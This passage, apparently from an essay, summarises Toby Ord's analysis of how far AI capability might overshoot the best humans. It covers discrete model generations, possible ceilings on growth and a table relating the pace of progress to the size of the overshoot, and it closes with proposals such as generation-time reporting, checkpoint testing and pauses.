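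The standard growth models don't capture this distinction because they treat improvement as continuous, so in them capability passes through every level and there is no overshoot. Ord shows that if the steps are discrete, capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely because training a model or making better chips will always take some minimum time. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord warns that self-improvement could enable larger jumps from one model release to the next, which would leave society no chance to learn from AI of intermediate ability.

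Today's pace of progress is also limited evidence of the pace when AI passes the best humans. Ord shows that we can't determine from returns measured over a finite period whether growth will eventually explode, because low returns can be followed by high ones. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. These reports would help to estimate the overshoot, because if a company's pace rises while its generation time stays constant, each generation is a larger step.

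### Growth that levels off

If improvement slowed sharply just above genius level, the overshoot would stay small even if developers did nothing to limit it. Ord expects any intelligence explosion to level off eventually. In one plausible course he sketches, progress starts at the speed of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the time needed to develop each new generation. It then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until it approaches some ceiling and flattens out.

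The ceiling could come from the limits of intelligence itself, the available energy and materials, the type of chip or algorithm, missing training data, or a weakness in the system that started the process. Most of these have no connection with human ability, so it would be a coincidence if they stopped AI just above the best humans. Training data is the most likely exception, because people wrote so much of it. Ord notes that recent progress has relied heavily on training with answers that a computer can check, and that performance may plateau where no such check exists. AI might then far exceed people in mathematics but stall near the best humans in other areas, such as writing novels. Ord presents early levelling-off as one possibility and doesn't forecast it.

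A nearby ceiling should announce itself in advance. In the simplest model of levelling off, capability grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA · (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. Suppose K is 25% above the best human. When AI has half the best human's capability, its percentage growth rate has already fallen to 60% of its initial value, and by the time it matches the best human, to 20%. The steady rise in Epoch AI's index shows no such slowdown. That is only weak evidence against a nearby ceiling, because companies have been spending more each year, which could hide a slowdown. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth in the real world to follow an S-shape and say that nobody knows at what point the frictions will set in.

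### How long a slight lead would last

The table shows how the pace of progress affects the largest possible overshoot and how long AI would remain near genius level. The last column gives the time the best systems would need to get from the top performer's level to 1.99 units above it, which equals the gap between the domain expert and the top performer.

| Pace compared with today's | Largest overshoot with six months between systems | Interval that keeps it at 0.42 units | Time to gain a further 1.99 units |
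|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.42 units | 6 months | 28 months |
| 2 times | 0.84 units | 3 months | 14 months |
| 5 times | 2.1 units | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| 10 times | 4.2 units | 18 days | 3 months |

At today's pace, AI would therefore stay fairly close to the best humans for about two years after passing them. AI Futures Project sets the bar for superintelligence at twice the gap between the median professional and the best human. If the lab's domain expert is treated as the median professional, AI would take nearly five years to reach that bar at today's pace, and less than six months at ten times that pace.

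The overshoot stays small if little progress happens between one system and the next. At twice today's pace, a developer could keep it small by building and testing a new system every three months. At ten times today's pace, each round could last only 18 days, which is probably too short for people to examine a system thoroughly. A developer could instead test versions saved during a training run and stop the run when one of them passes the best humans in an important field. Ord lists similar measures, including limits on how much capability may rise per month and compulsory pauses at set levels.

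A pause that begins just after AI passes the best humans prolongs the stage in which AI's lead is small. A pause before that point can increase the overshoot if researchers keep improving their algorithms and companies keep buying chips during it. At today's pace, a year of accumulated progress would add 0.84 units to the next step, unless the developer spread it over several smaller training runs.
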